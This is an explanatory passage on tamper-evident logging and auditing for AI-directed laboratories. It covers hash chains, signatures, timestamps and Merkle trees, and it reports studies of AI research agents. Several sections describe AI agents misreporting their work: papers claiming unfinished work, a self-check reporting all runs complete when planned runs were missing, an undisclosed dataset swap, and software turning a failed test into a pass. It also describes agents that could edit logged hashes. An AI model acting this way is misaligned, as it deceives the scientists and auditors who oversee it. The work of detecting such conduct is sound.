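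Some of the best evidence on how useful these recorders are comes from staged accidents. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (2024), Winfield, Webb and colleagues had volunteers act out two incidents at a warehouse. One volunteer wore a powered suit that helps people lift heavy objects, with a recorder set up to store 12 values every second. Two other volunteers, who had not seen the events, then investigated by interviewing the witnesses and examining the data.

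In the more serious incident, the wearer fell while lifting boxes. All the recorded values dropped to zero at that moment, and the investigators took this as clear evidence that the suit had lost power. They were right, because the team had disconnected it as part of the script. The wearer's account that the suit had stopped responding also fitted the data.

The other incident was a scuffle in which a co-worker fell. The recorder showed no arm movement by the suit, which suggested that the wearer had not pushed him. But a fault that day had kept the recorder from capturing muscle-sensor data, so the investigators could not be confident. They recommended an alarm to warn the wearer if those sensors fail. Similarly, the orchestrator in a self-driving laboratory could start each run only after confirming that the balance, the temperature probe and the camera are all sending new data.

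## Making records whose alteration can be detected

The balance reading of 44 µL is useful only if it is still the number the balance reported. A laboratory can make its records tamper-evident, so that a later check can detect a change, although it cannot make a computer file impossible to change. The right defence depends on who might make the change.

### Who might alter a record

The person most likely to alter a record is a careless user. A chemist who sees 44 µL next to an order for 50 µL might take it for a typing error and change it. An AI agent with write access might do the same to make the log match its report. An administrator can edit the database directly, which may leave no trace in the notebook's list of changes. The laboratory might also want to change a record, for example if it has already told a customer that the reaction used 50 µL. The laboratory is the hardest to guard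 against because it controls the database, the backups and usually the passwords and keys.

### Hashes and hash chains

SHA-256, a common hashing method, gives any file a 64-character hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A reader who has the original hash can therefore detect a change to the file. But if the laboratory stores the hash next to the file, anyone who can change one can probably change both.

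A hash chain makes this harder by linking the entries in a log. In a simple design, the hash of entry *i* is

*h<sub>i</sub>* = SHA-256(*i*, *h*<sub>*i*−1</sub>, *e<sub>i</sub>*)

where *e<sub>i</sub>* is the entry's content and *h*<sub>*i*−1</sub> is the previous entry's hash. The first entry has no predecessor, so *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the word "GENESIS" instead. Three entries from Experiment 17 could look like this, with short invented hashes:

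| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI agent orders 50 µL at 80 °C | GENESIS | `a31f` |
| 2 | Robot delivers 44 µL and reaches 76 °C | `a31f` | `7c02` |
| 3 | Analyser reports a yield of 62% | `7c02` | `e95b` |

Suppose someone changes 44 µL to 50 µL in entry 2. The checking program recomputes that entry's hash and gets `1d88` instead of the stored `7c02`, so the check fails. If the person also replaces the stored hash with `1d88`, entry 2 passes, but the check fails at entry 3, which still lists the previous hash as `7c02`.

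Someone who controls the whole log can hide the alteration by changing the previous hash in entry 3 to `1d88` and recomputing that entry's hash, which becomes `40ba`. The altered log then passes every check. They could also delete entry 3, because the first two entries form a valid chain on their own. To detect either change, a reader needs a copy of the original last hash, `e95b`, stored where that person could not change it.

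The program also has to format each entry the same way every time, or an extra space would look like tampering. *Traceable World State* (2026), which describes a hash-chained log for robots, therefore fixes the order of the fields and removes unnecessary spaces before computing the hash. Its checking program stops at the first invalid line and reports the line number and the cause. The program in *AuditWeave* (2026) checks every entry, which helps an investigator who wants to know how many were changed.

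Möller and colleagues use a hash chain on their flow-chemistry robot. Whenever the robot's state changes, the software adds an entry with the person or program responsible, the action, the time, and hashes of the robot's complete state before and after the change. The "after" hash in one entry should also match the "before" hash in the next. If it doesn't, something may have changed the state without adding an entry. Anyone in full control of the robot's computer could still rewrite the chain from the beginning without detection, unless somebody else has a copy of its latest hash.

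### Digital signatures

A digital signature is a code that the signer computes from the data using a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the robot's computer signs each entry, an administrator who changes 44 µL to 50 µL can recompute the hashes but can't produce valid signatures without the private key.

How well signatures protect a log depends on who can use the signing key. If an AI agent can have a program sign anything, it can get a valid signature on a false entry. If two programs share a key, the signature does not show which one used it. The laboratory usually holds all the keys, so it can rewrite a log and sign the new version.

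The open-source notebook eLabFTW gives each user a pair of keys and protects the private one with a passphrase. According to eLabFTW's *Traceability and auditability*, the user chooses a meaning for each signature, such as "Review" or "Approval". The software then saves the signed data with the signature, the public key and a small checking program, so a reader can verify the signature without access to the notebook. The reader still needs evidence that the key belongs to the person named. The signature's date comes from the laboratory's own software, so a laboratory could set its clock back and sign a new record with an old date.

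### Trusted timestamps

To prove when a record existed, a laboratory can use a timestamping authority, an outside organisation that certifies the time at which it received a hash. An internet standard called RFC 3161 defines how this works. In eLabFTW, it takes four steps:

1. The notebook exports the entry to a file and computes the file's hash.
2. It sends only the hash to the authority.
3. The authority adds the time, signs the hash and time together, and returns the result, called a token.
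4. The notebook stores the file and the token together.

A reader can later recompute the file's hash, compare it with the one in the token, and check the authority's signature. The authority never sees the data. eLabFTW's default authority is a free academic service, and two of the paid or registered services on its list are qualified under the European Union's rules for electronic signatures and timestamps. Stanford's similar service for research data computes the hash in the user's browser and sends it to several authorities. Starling Lab also recommends using several authorities for redundancy, and estimates that the proof takes up a few kilobytes at most.

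One timestamp can protect a whole chain. If an authority timestamps `e95b` at 03:00, the token also covers the first two entries, because `e95b` depends on them. Someone who changes 44 µL to 50 µL a week later can build a valid chain ending in `40ba`, but any new token for it will have the later date. A change made at 02:55 would go unnoticed, so the laboratory should timestamp the chain often, perhaps after every experiment. The token shows only that the data existed by 03:00, not that the robot produced them that night.

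eLabFTW timestamps an entry when a user clicks a button. eLabFTW's *Frequently asked questions* says this is needed only by someone who may have to prove that they had an invention before another person patented it. That user knows which entries matter. In an AI-directed campaign, nobody may know until months later which reading will be disputed, so it is safer for the orchestrator to timestamp everything automatically.

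### Merkle trees and outside witnesses

Checking a hash chain from its beginning requires every entry. This is inconvenient if the log has a million entries, or if the reader is allowed to see only Experiment 17. A Merkle tree solves the problem by combining hashes in pairs until only one is left, called the root. With four entries, and *H* standing for the hash calculation:

*h*<sub>12</sub> = *H*(*h*<sub>1</sub>, *h*<sub>2</sub>)

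*h*<sub>34</sub> = *H*(*h*<sub>3</sub>, *h*<sub>4</sub>)

root = *H*(*h*<sub>12</sub>, *h*<sub>34</sub>)

To prove that the 44 µL entry is in the log, the laboratory gives the reader that entry, *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>34</sub>. The reader computes *h*<sub>2</sub> from the entry, then *h*<sub>12</sub>, and then the root. If the result matches a root that an authority has timestamped, the entry was in the log at that time. Each additional hash in the proof doubles the number of entries the log can hold, so 20 hashes are enough for a log of 2<sup>20</sup> (1,048,576) entries. With SHA-256, those 20 hashes total 640 bytes.

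A similar proof can show that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order. *NovaFabric* (2026) credits Crosby and Wallach with making both kinds of proof efficient. Certificate Transparency, which keeps public logs of the certificates that identify websites, later used Merkle trees across the internet.

A laboratory could still keep two logs. It could timestamp one version that records 44 µL and another that records 50 µL on the same night, then show the first to a safety inspector and the second to a customer. Both versions would pass every check. An outside witness, such as a partner university, can expose this by saving each new root and accepting only roots that extend the previous log. If the inspector and the customer both compare their logs with the witness's root, only one log will match.

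| Defence | Whose changes it can reveal | How someone could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | A careless user, or an AI agent that can edit entries but not recompute the chain | Recompute the later hashes, or cut off the end |
| Signatures | An administrator without the private key | Get access to the key, or delete the latest entries |
| Outside timestamps | The laboratory, if it makes the change after the timestamp | Make the change earlier, or timestamp two versions |
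| Outside witness | A laboratory that shows different logs to different people | Persuade the witness to cooperate |

### Whether a blockchain adds anything

A blockchain is a hash-chained ledger with copies on many computers, which follow a common rule to agree on each new entry. On a public blockchain, no single organisation can rewrite an old entry without detection, because the other computers would have to accept the change.

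In *IntegriLAB*, Easmin, Veronese and colleagues (2026) argue for using a public blockchain in a laboratory notebook. They point out that most notebooks store their records in a database controlled by one institution or vendor, where an administrator could alter or delete entries. Moving the database to another system could also change its timestamps by accident. Git, the version-control system that many researchers use for code, does not solve this because people can rewrite its history. Hashes can confirm that data are unchanged, but according to the paper they do not create a verifiable audit trail once the data leave a controlled environment. The blockchain would provide evidence that does not depend on trusting the institution.

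Their notebook, developed at King's College London for brain-imaging research, connects documents in Overleaf, datasets in DataLad and code on GitHub. Researchers can certify important stages of a project through LabTrace, which records them on Algorand, a public blockchain. Easmin and colleagues cite a figure of about 0.000008 kilowatt-hours per Algorand transaction, or 8 kilowatt-hours per million, although blockchains have a reputation for wasting energy. An affiliated research group develops LabTrace, so the team has an interest in the technology's success.

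*Trustworthy Provenance for Big Data Science* (2025) argues that, in research involving several institutions, a shared ledger could connect the experiments and workflows that many provenance tools record separately. The paper also warns that the type of blockchain affects how well the system scales, who governs it and how secure it is.

The opposing view is that simpler tools can give a laboratory the same protection. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) describes a ledger that an organisation could run as a signed internal log, occasionally anchored by storing its latest hash with an outside service. *AuditWeave* goes further and says that one append-only file and a checking program are enough to detect tampering. These can detect a careless edit, but not a change by someone who can recompute the hash chain. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which favours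 blockchain anchoring, points out that the reader still has to trust whoever runs the log.

Outside timestamps answer most of that objection. To backdate the record of Experiment 17, the laboratory would need the help of a timestamping authority, or of all three if it used three and the reader checked every token. A blockchain would not store the experiment any more safely either, because usually only the hashes of sensitive records go on the chain. If the laboratory loses the file, the blockchain can't restore it.

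The difference matters most when several organisations write to one ledger and none trusts another to run it, as might happen when competing companies share a robot. It also matters when the readers can't agree on an authority or witness to trust. A blockchain that runs only on the laboratory's own computers would be little help in either case, since the laboratory could change every copy. For a single laboratory with a regulator or a journal as its reader, a signed log, frequent timestamps and one outside witness should be enough.

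eLabFTW lets laboratories choose. Easmin and colleagues list it as having no blockchain support, but the documentation for version 6.1 describes two options. One records an entry's hash on Bloxberg, a blockchain run by a consortium. The other is a commercial pilot called SciMatic Proof, which returns a signed receipt, collects receipts in a Merkle tree, and writes the root to a blockchain about once a minute. The receipt that eLabFTW saves dates from before the root is on the blockchain, so the laboratory has to download a newer copy later to have the complete proof.

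### What the notebook and the research assistant protect

Besides signatures and timestamps, eLabFTW keeps every saved version of an entry's main text. Deleting an entry hides it but leaves it in the database, and users can restore it. A separate audit log records logins, account changes, exports and new signatures. eLabFTW describes this log as immutable, but the documentation does not describe a hash chain or an outside copy. These features should expose or reverse a user's mistake. If an administrator with direct access to the database may have altered records, the timestamped and signed files are better evidence, especially if the laboratory keeps copies elsewhere.

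K-Dense BYOK, the AI research assistant that logs its agent's actions separately from the agent's own notebook, protects its records less than the title of Brueckner and colleagues' paper suggests. The text describes entries that the software adds and never erases, along with SHA-256 hashes of the files involved. It does not describe a hash that links one entry to the next, although the title includes the phrase "Hash-Chained Lab Notebook".

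The file hashes still let the application mark a citation as out of date when the agent cites a graph in its notebook and later produces a new version. When the agent corrects a notebook entry, the old one stays visible with a line through it. But the software stores no hash for files over 512 MB, and it can miss a change that leaves a file's size and modification time the same. An agent could also change a file and then use its command access to replace the file's hash in the log. Without a chain or an outside copy, nothing in the log would reveal the change.

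### Proposals for logs of AI agents

Several designs from 2026 are meant to keep the log out of the agent's reach. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a service on a separate computer that decides whether an agent may use a tool and adds each decision to a hash chain. The agent's computer holds no keys. When the service checks the chain, it can distinguish a missing entry from altered content or a broken link. It can also give the latest hash to an operator, who can store it in a transparency log or in storage that doesn't allow changes. The paper acknowledges that without such a copy, someone with enough access could rewrite the whole chain undetected.

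*NovaFabric* packages the record of an agent's session and adds a signature, an RFC 3161 timestamp and a place in a Merkle tree. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) propose anchoring agents' records on a blockchain. The individual techniques are old, and *NovaFabric* claims only its combination of them as new. It traces hash chains for timestamping back to a 1991 paper by Haber and Stornetta.

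Ordinary agent software has adopted little of this. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined sixteen frameworks for running AI agents and found none whose record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three had append-only logs, one with a checksum that the same software computed. The other thirteen had neither.

### Lost keys and lawful deletion

A laboratory that loses a private key can't sign new entries with it, but the old signatures remain valid as long as readers have the public key. A stolen key is worse, because the thief can sign false records and give them old dates. Timestamps from an outside authority limit the damage. If the laboratory discovers on Friday that somebody stole the robot's key on Wednesday, readers can still trust a signature timestamped on Tuesday. Any signature without a timestamp is in doubt, even if it is genuine.

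Schneier and Kelsey developed another defence in the 1990s. Their system changes the key as the log grows and destroys the old ones, so an intruder who steals the current key can't alter earlier entries unnoticed. A laboratory could still do so if it secretly kept the old keys.

A laboratory sometimes has to delete information without breaking the chain. A technician might have a legal right to have video of herself erased, for example. The log in *aiAuthZ* encrypts sensitive content, and the chain covers a hash of that content instead of the encrypted copy. When the retention period ends, the software erases the encrypted content, marks the entry as redacted, and adds the redaction to the chain. The chain still passes its checks, and a reader can see that an entry existed and when the laboratory removed its content.

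The remaining hash can reveal the deleted content. If that content was only a volume in whole microlitres, a reader could hash every plausible volume until one matched. Adding a long random number to the content before hashing prevents this, provided the laboratory deletes the random number too. This matters even more on a public blockchain, where nobody can remove the hash.

A laboratory could also misuse deletion to hide an awkward result. The log would show that someone had removed the content of entry 2, but not that the content was a volume of 44 µL. The redaction entry should therefore include the legal reason and the name of the person who approved it. Storing personal information separately from measurements also helps, because a technician's name or video can then be erased without erasing the delivered volume.

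### False entries and missing ones

If the laboratory had recorded the pipette's 50 µL instead of the balance's 44 µL, the hash chain, signature and timestamp would all be valid, but the recorded volume would be wrong. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) similarly notes that, for records of AI training, an intact chain shows that nobody edited the record afterwards, but not that the record came from the process it is supposed to describe.

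Dai and colleagues tested this by adding a hash chain to the log of aider, a programming assistant, and making the software write false records as it ran. The software left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had not written in another 14. The hash chain passed its checks in all 28 runs.

Omissions can also happen without any intent to deceive. In the same study, an unmodified program called SWE-agent left tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 runs. It rejected some of the model's replies, for instance because they contained several tool calls at once, and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections, so the records looked complete.

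Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that stronger protection of a log can't reveal runs that were left out of it. Zhao compares two possible histories. In one, the laboratory ran Experiment 17 once and got 62%. In the other, it ran the reaction three times, got 55%, 57% and 62%, and logged only the best result. The log, including its hashes, signatures and timestamps, is identical in both cases, so no method that reads only the log can tell which history is true.

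An independent record can expose false entries in the agent software's own log. Dai and colleagues placed a second logging program between the agent software and the model, and also recorded which processes ran and which files changed. Comparing this record with the agent software's log exposed all 28 false records. In a later test, with the rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls matched the second record exactly, which is useful because the operator can't change the provider's copies.

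The second record can also contain false data. In another trial, the agent software changed a failed test result to a pass before either the model or the log received it, so the record of messages contained the same false result. Only the separate record of processes showed the failure, because it included the test program's failure code. The study used short programming tasks. A laboratory would also need independent records of physical work, for example from a balance or an analyser that keeps its own list of runs.

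A laboratory can also make omissions harder to hide by logging and timestamping each order before the robot starts. If someone later leaves out a disappointing yield, the log will still contain the order with no result. This would not reveal an experiment that a chemist ran by hand and never logged, though the catalyst bottle might weigh less than it should given the recorded experiments.

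## Whether an auditor can trace a result from the logs

Even if the log of Experiment 17 passes every check for tampering, an auditor may be unable to tell where the 62% result came from, or may trace it to the wrong conditions.

### The argument from logs to auditability

The usual argument for detailed logging is that if a laboratory records everything its software and instruments do, somebody can later trace any result back to its source. The conclusion follows only if five things are true:

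1. The record is complete, so it includes the runs with disappointing yields.
2. The entries are true. If the log gives 44 µL, the robot delivered 44 µL.
3. Nobody has altered the entries.
4. The links are right. The 62% came from `vial17`, and the conditions listed beside it are the ones in that vial.
5. An auditor can find the relevant entries in a reasonable time.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold. A balance helps with the second, and a hash chain helps with the third. Neither would stop a program from pairing the 62% with the planned conditions. A more complete record can also make the fifth harder to satisfy, because the auditor has more to search.

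Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, add that a log may link a sentence in a report to the earlier draft it came from without showing whether the data it mentions support it. They want each scientific claim to have its own identifier, with links to its evidence and to the outcome of any check. In their example, an AI agent credits a method with a 4.2-point gain in accuracy, although the log of the experiment contains a lower figure or no improvement at all. An ordinary log has the claim in a model reply and the evidence in a separate file. With linked claims, an auditor could search for every claim that failed a check without reading the rest of the log.

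### Four measures

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose four ways to measure how auditable an AI agent's work is. They had agents that search the literature in mind, but the definitions also fit a laboratory report. Suppose a report on Experiment 17 makes four claims:

| Claim | Source cited | Does the source support it? | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
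| The yield was 62% | Analyser's result | Yes | 2 minutes |
| The previous best was 60% | Table of earlier results | Yes | 3 minutes |
| The reaction ran at 80 °C | AI agent's order | No, it gives only the planned temperature | 10 minutes |
| More catalyst raised the yield | None | There is no source | 25 minutes |

Provenance coverage is the share of claims with a complete path back to a source. Three of the four claims have such a path, so coverage is 0.75.

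Provenance soundness is the share of citations in which the source supports the claim. A checker estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly each source implies its claim, and counts the citation if the estimate is above a chosen threshold. If two of three citations pass, soundness is 0.67.

Contradiction transparency measures what fraction of the conflicts between sources the report mentions. The pipette's record implies 50 µL and the balance's implies 44 µL. If this is the only conflict and the report doesn't mention it, the score is 0.

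Audit effort is the average time an expert needs to check a claim, given its path and sources. For this report it is 10 minutes. Rasheed and colleagues consider work auditable only if checking it takes far less effort than producing it.

A laboratory could raise coverage by attaching a source to every sentence, so coverage has to be measured together with soundness. Contradiction transparency is hard to calculate because someone must first find all the conflicts. A laboratory without a balance would have no conflict about the volume to report, but its record would be worse. Rasheed and colleagues suggest estimating audit effort by counting the steps and sources on a claim's path, which is quicker than timing people. But the claim about more catalyst, which took the longest to check, has no path to count. None of the four measures would reveal a run that the laboratory never logged.

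### What traces reveal that papers hide

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two systems that carry out computational research and write it up, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task, classifying strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the models could not have seen the answers in training. In some tests they secretly reversed 30% of the labels in the test data, so even a program that applied the rule correctly should have scored only about 70%.

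One Agent Laboratory run reported 71%, but its code showed that it had used only part of the data. In another run, the system made up its own dataset, and the reason recorded in its logs was faster training or prototyping. Neither run's paper disclosed the change.

Both systems also had a scoring step that chose which experiment to write up and could see the test results. To find out whether it used them, Luo and colleagues reversed the order of the test scores for five candidate experiments, leaving the training and validation scores unchanged. The scoring step systematically favoured experiments with good test scores, even when their other scores were poor. This resembles running many experiments and publishing the luckiest, and the resulting paper would not show that it had happened.

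Luo and colleagues then had a language model look for such flaws. It was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. Even with this extra material, it was still wrong in about a quarter of cases when it knew which kinds of flaw to look for.

Outsiders often can't trace a result from the logs because they don't have them. *Autonomous Research Agents* examined 24 research systems and found that 83% had released their code but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

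Releasing the logs may not be enough either. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, gave nine AI agents 15 open research problems each, most of them from scientists at US national laboratories. All the work was computational. Each agent had to submit a paper, its code and its logs, and was told that the numbers in the paper had to trace to the logs. Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed an integrity check. The paper did not match the code in 90, reported numbers that contradicted the evidence in 85, and claimed work that the agent had not completed in 68. In 128 submissions, required files or records, such as a dated plan or a list of what the agent had tried, were missing or inadequate.

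A paper failed the check if it failed even one criterion. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents passed on none.

A log can appear complete when planned runs are missing from it. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four methods at each of two settings, but the program it wrote to launch the experiments included them at only one. It then wrote a second program to check that everything had run. Because this program took its list of experiments from the launcher, it reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though four planned runs were missing. A laboratory would make the same mistake if it checked its results against the orchestrator's queue instead of the plan the scientist approved.

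### Real numbers from the wrong run

An unsupported number in a paper may exist in the AI agent's files under a different experiment, measurement or run, rather than being invented. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) went back to Lee and colleagues' data and labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. Of these, 158 traced to the right source and 45 were settings or extraction errors. The other 53 had no proper support, but 47 of them were in the agent's files, mismatched in this way. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that about four in five unsupported numbers are of this kind.

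In one paper, an agent reported a standard deviation as if it were an error. Another paper credited the proposed method with a competing method's score of 0.9992. A third reported an overhead of 1.57, but the only match in the files was a step's running time of 1.57 seconds.

Pairing the 62% with the planned conditions of Experiment 17 would be the same kind of mistake, and searching the files for "62" would not reveal it. In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' tests, between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers passed a search for the reported value.

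Their own checker also uses context, scoring how many words the text around a number shares with the label of a matching entry in the files. It then repeats the search with ten nearby wrong numbers, and certifies the original only if its score is high enough and beats all ten. For the 62%, the wrong numbers would be 52, 54, 56, 58, 60, 64, 66, 68, 70 and 72. One of these, 60, is the previous best yield, so it also appears in the files as a yield. If 60 scored as well as 62, the checker would not certify 62, even though it is correct.

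This caution makes the checker's certificates reliable. It certified 85 of the labelled numbers, and people had traced 78 of those (92%) to the right source. But it certifies only about a quarter of the numbers in a paper. In the final test, people could trace 19 of the 31 numbers it had not certified, so a missing certificate is not evidence of a mistake, though it is a reason to look further.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also applied the checker to 99 of the submissions. It certified an average of 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. It seemed to recognise traceable numbers about equally well for all the agents, so the gap probably reflects how the agents worked.

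### The synchrotron audit

Luthra and colleagues audited physical experiments. In three sessions held weeks apart, one scientist directed five AI agents that mapped nanoparticle films with X-rays. A lead agent took the scientist's instructions and passed work to four specialists, which ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose the next position and produced live plots. The sessions totalled more than 50 active hours, and the complete transcripts contain 4,794 messages.

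Nobody had marked the decisions in these messages at the time, so the audit had to find them afterwards. Language models did this in four steps:

1. Two raters labelled the purpose of each message, such as an idea, a decision or a question, without seeing who had sent it.
2. Two separate passes read the promising messages in context and listed the ideas, decisions, findings and corrections in them. If only one pass found an event, at least two of three verifiers had to confirm it.
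3. The audit linked the events. A decision could take up an idea or rely on a finding. A correction pointed to the mistaken statement, the message that first caught it and the report of the fix. Each link needed the agreement of two out of three verifiers.
4. It then linked decisions to the changes agents made in their code, and those changes to later findings.

In one of the resulting chains, the scientist remarked that measurement 460 seemed to have an extra peak. The lead agent asked the analysis agent to compare it with neighbouring measurements. The analysis agent's first script missed the peak, so the agent found its rough position on the plotted curves and wrote a second script that located it. The team then used the peak to guide later measurements. An auditor who wonders why the instrument spent so long in one area can follow the chain back to the scientist's remark.

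| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 1,362 | 1,881 | 1,551 |
| Decisions | 467 | 696 | 470 |
| Decisions that drew on another participant's input | 52% | 44% | 49% |
| Decisions with no link to an earlier idea or finding | 12% | 15% | 10% |
| Corrections | 87 | 162 | 143 |
| Corrections involving at least two participants | 61% | 68% | 59% |
| Corrections with no message found that introduced the error | 6% | 10% | 10% |

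Between 59% and 68% of corrections involved more than one participant. Typically one participant made the mistake and another noticed it, and sometimes a third fixed it. The same participant did all three in only 7% to 13% of corrections. An auditor with only one agent's log would therefore have missed part of most corrections.

Although the transcripts were complete, the audit found no earlier idea or finding behind 206 of the 1,633 decisions, or about one in eight. In 12 corrections, it found something that needed fixing but no message that anyone had fixed it. The audit may have missed some links that exist in the transcripts, and in other cases nobody may have written the reason down. The transcripts also contain only what the participants wrote, and an agent's stated reason may not be the actual reason for its choice.

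### Whether a language model can do the auditing

A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, carried out this audit, and the agents it audited ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The two models might share biases that lead the auditor to accept links a person would question.

Luthra and colleagues tested this by having two OpenAI models check the chains and a person check a sample of them. A chain passed only if every link was right, including who was credited with each step. The OpenAI models confirmed 79% to 94% of the chains they checked, depending on the model and the type of chain, and the person confirmed 62% to 86%. When the team counted only the corrections that both OpenAI models confirmed, the share involving several participants was 58% to 70%, almost the same as before. In a sample of 450 decisions, the share drawing on other participants fell from 42–52% to 37–46%.

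This is good evidence that the main findings don't depend on one company's models, but weaker evidence that language models can replace human auditors. The person checked 34 randomly chosen chains and rejected eight. The published counts imply that GPT-5.6 Sol accepted all eight and GPT-6 Astra accepted seven. The person may have been wrong about some of them, and Luthra and colleagues treat neither people nor models as the final authority. But if the person was right, adding a second or third model would have caught almost none of the mistakes.

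The human annotators were probably not independent, because their initials match those of two of the paper's authors. The chain checks covered links that the audit had found, so they show whether those links are correct better than they show whether the audit missed any. The study involved one scientist, one instrument and one agent platform. A scientist who wrote less to the agents, or spoke to colleagues in the room, would leave less information in the transcript. Luthra and colleagues published their definitions, their prompts and an excerpt of the results, but outsiders have to request the full audit data, and the facility's security policy may limit what they can see.

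Other tests of language-model auditors have had mixed results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence as their human annotators. It recognised 95% of the traceable numbers but accepted 19 of the 47 that came from the wrong source. How strict a verdict is can also depend on the judge. Lee and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to grade all the papers, including its own. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of them, it passed 12 on integrity, whereas GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. Both judges rated the OpenAI agents' papers cleanest, so simple favouritism is a less likely explanation for GPT-6 Astra's high score.

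Language models are better at tracing results when the record already contains the links between them. University of Michigan's *Transparency, Provenance, and Trustworthiness* describes DREAMS, a system that runs materials simulations. DREAMS gives every tool result a reference number and requires the AI agent to give a reason for each setting it chooses. For settings that people have marked as sensitive, the agent must also cite the earlier result that supplied the value. Ordinary code checks that the cited result exists and has the same value. A language model then judges whether that result is a sensible source, since an agent could cite a real number from an unrelated calculation.

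The developers tested five models as the judge on 145 cases, 83 of which were fakes written to look convincing. Each model approved between 1 and 7 fakes and wrongly flagged between 1 and 10 of the 62 legitimate results. Claude Fable 5 had the best balance, approving three fakes and flagging one legitimate result. In one run, judging used about 10% of the tokens, far fewer than the work being judged. Error rates on new cases are probably higher, because the developers wrote the test cases and used them to tune the judge's rules.

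### Finding the step that went wrong

Once auditors know a result is wrong, they still have to find the step that caused it, which may come long before anything looks unusual. In Claude Fable 5's case, the missing runs affected the final paper, but the fault was in the launcher. Rasheed and colleagues cite an analysis of about 1,642 traces from systems with several AI agents, which attributed 44.2% of failures to specification errors, such as misunderstanding the task or dividing it up badly. After such a mistake, each later tool call may run without an error.

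Luthra and colleagues identified the message that introduced the error for 356 of 392 corrections (91%). This result is weaker than it looks because their audit started from mistakes that somebody had already noticed and usually explained. It could not count mistakes that nobody caught. They also cite research showing that automatically identifying which agent and which step caused a failure remains difficult. Newer tools, including StepFinder and AgentDebugX (both 2026), are designed to help locate the fault.

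An auditor has more to check when the experiment is physical. Suppose a colleague repeats Experiment 17 at 50 µL and 80 °C and gets a yield of 57% instead of the original 62%. The auditor works backwards from the 62% and finds that recalculating from the data file gives the same yield and that the barcode matches the vial. The next possible causes to check are the volume and the temperature. The auditor can't tell from the log which one mattered, or whether either did. To find out, the laboratory would have to run the reaction at 44 µL and 80 °C, and again at 50 µL and 76 °C, preferably several times each.

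### The A-Lab dispute

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. The evidence for each compound was an X-ray diffraction pattern, a set of peaks that depends on how the atoms in a material are arranged. Software interpreted the patterns.

The outside researchers who disputed these results could check, without using the robots, whether the diffraction patterns identified the compounds unambiguously and whether the compounds were already known. Materials with similar structures can have very similar patterns, so a pattern that closely matches the target's may come from a different material.

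The laboratory's team, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, responded in *Author Correction*. They explained that by "novel" they had meant new to the A-Lab's prediction platform, not necessarily new to science, and they changed the wording. They also reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand, and reviewers assessed this work. The new analysis supported the platform's conclusion for 36 of 40 compounds and was inconclusive for the other four. The team removed a further compound, Zn<sub>2</sub>Cr<sub>3</sub>FeO<sub>8</sub>, because the training data had included it by mistake. These changes reduced the number of successes from 41 to 36, and the team replaced "novel materials" in the paper's title with "inorganic materials".

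The correction partly supports both sides. The platform interpreted most of its patterns correctly, at least according to its own team's reviewed analysis, but the critics were right that the paper claimed too much. Auditing 17 days of laboratory work took a lot of effort, and the correction did not appear until 2026.

Better logs would have helped with only some of these problems. A link from the prediction model to its training data could have let a program find the misplaced compound before publication. But a more detailed record of the diffraction measurements would not have identified the four inconclusive compounds, because diffraction alone could not settle what they were. The laboratory would have needed another kind of measurement on the original samples.

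The dispute over novelty came from a missing definition. Yin and colleagues suggest linking a claim of novelty to the sample, its diffraction pattern, the database entry and the threshold used to judge novelty. A reader could then see that "novel" meant absent from one particular list. Similarly, the claim that Experiment 17 set a new record needs a rule for whether the yield of an unplanned reaction counts.
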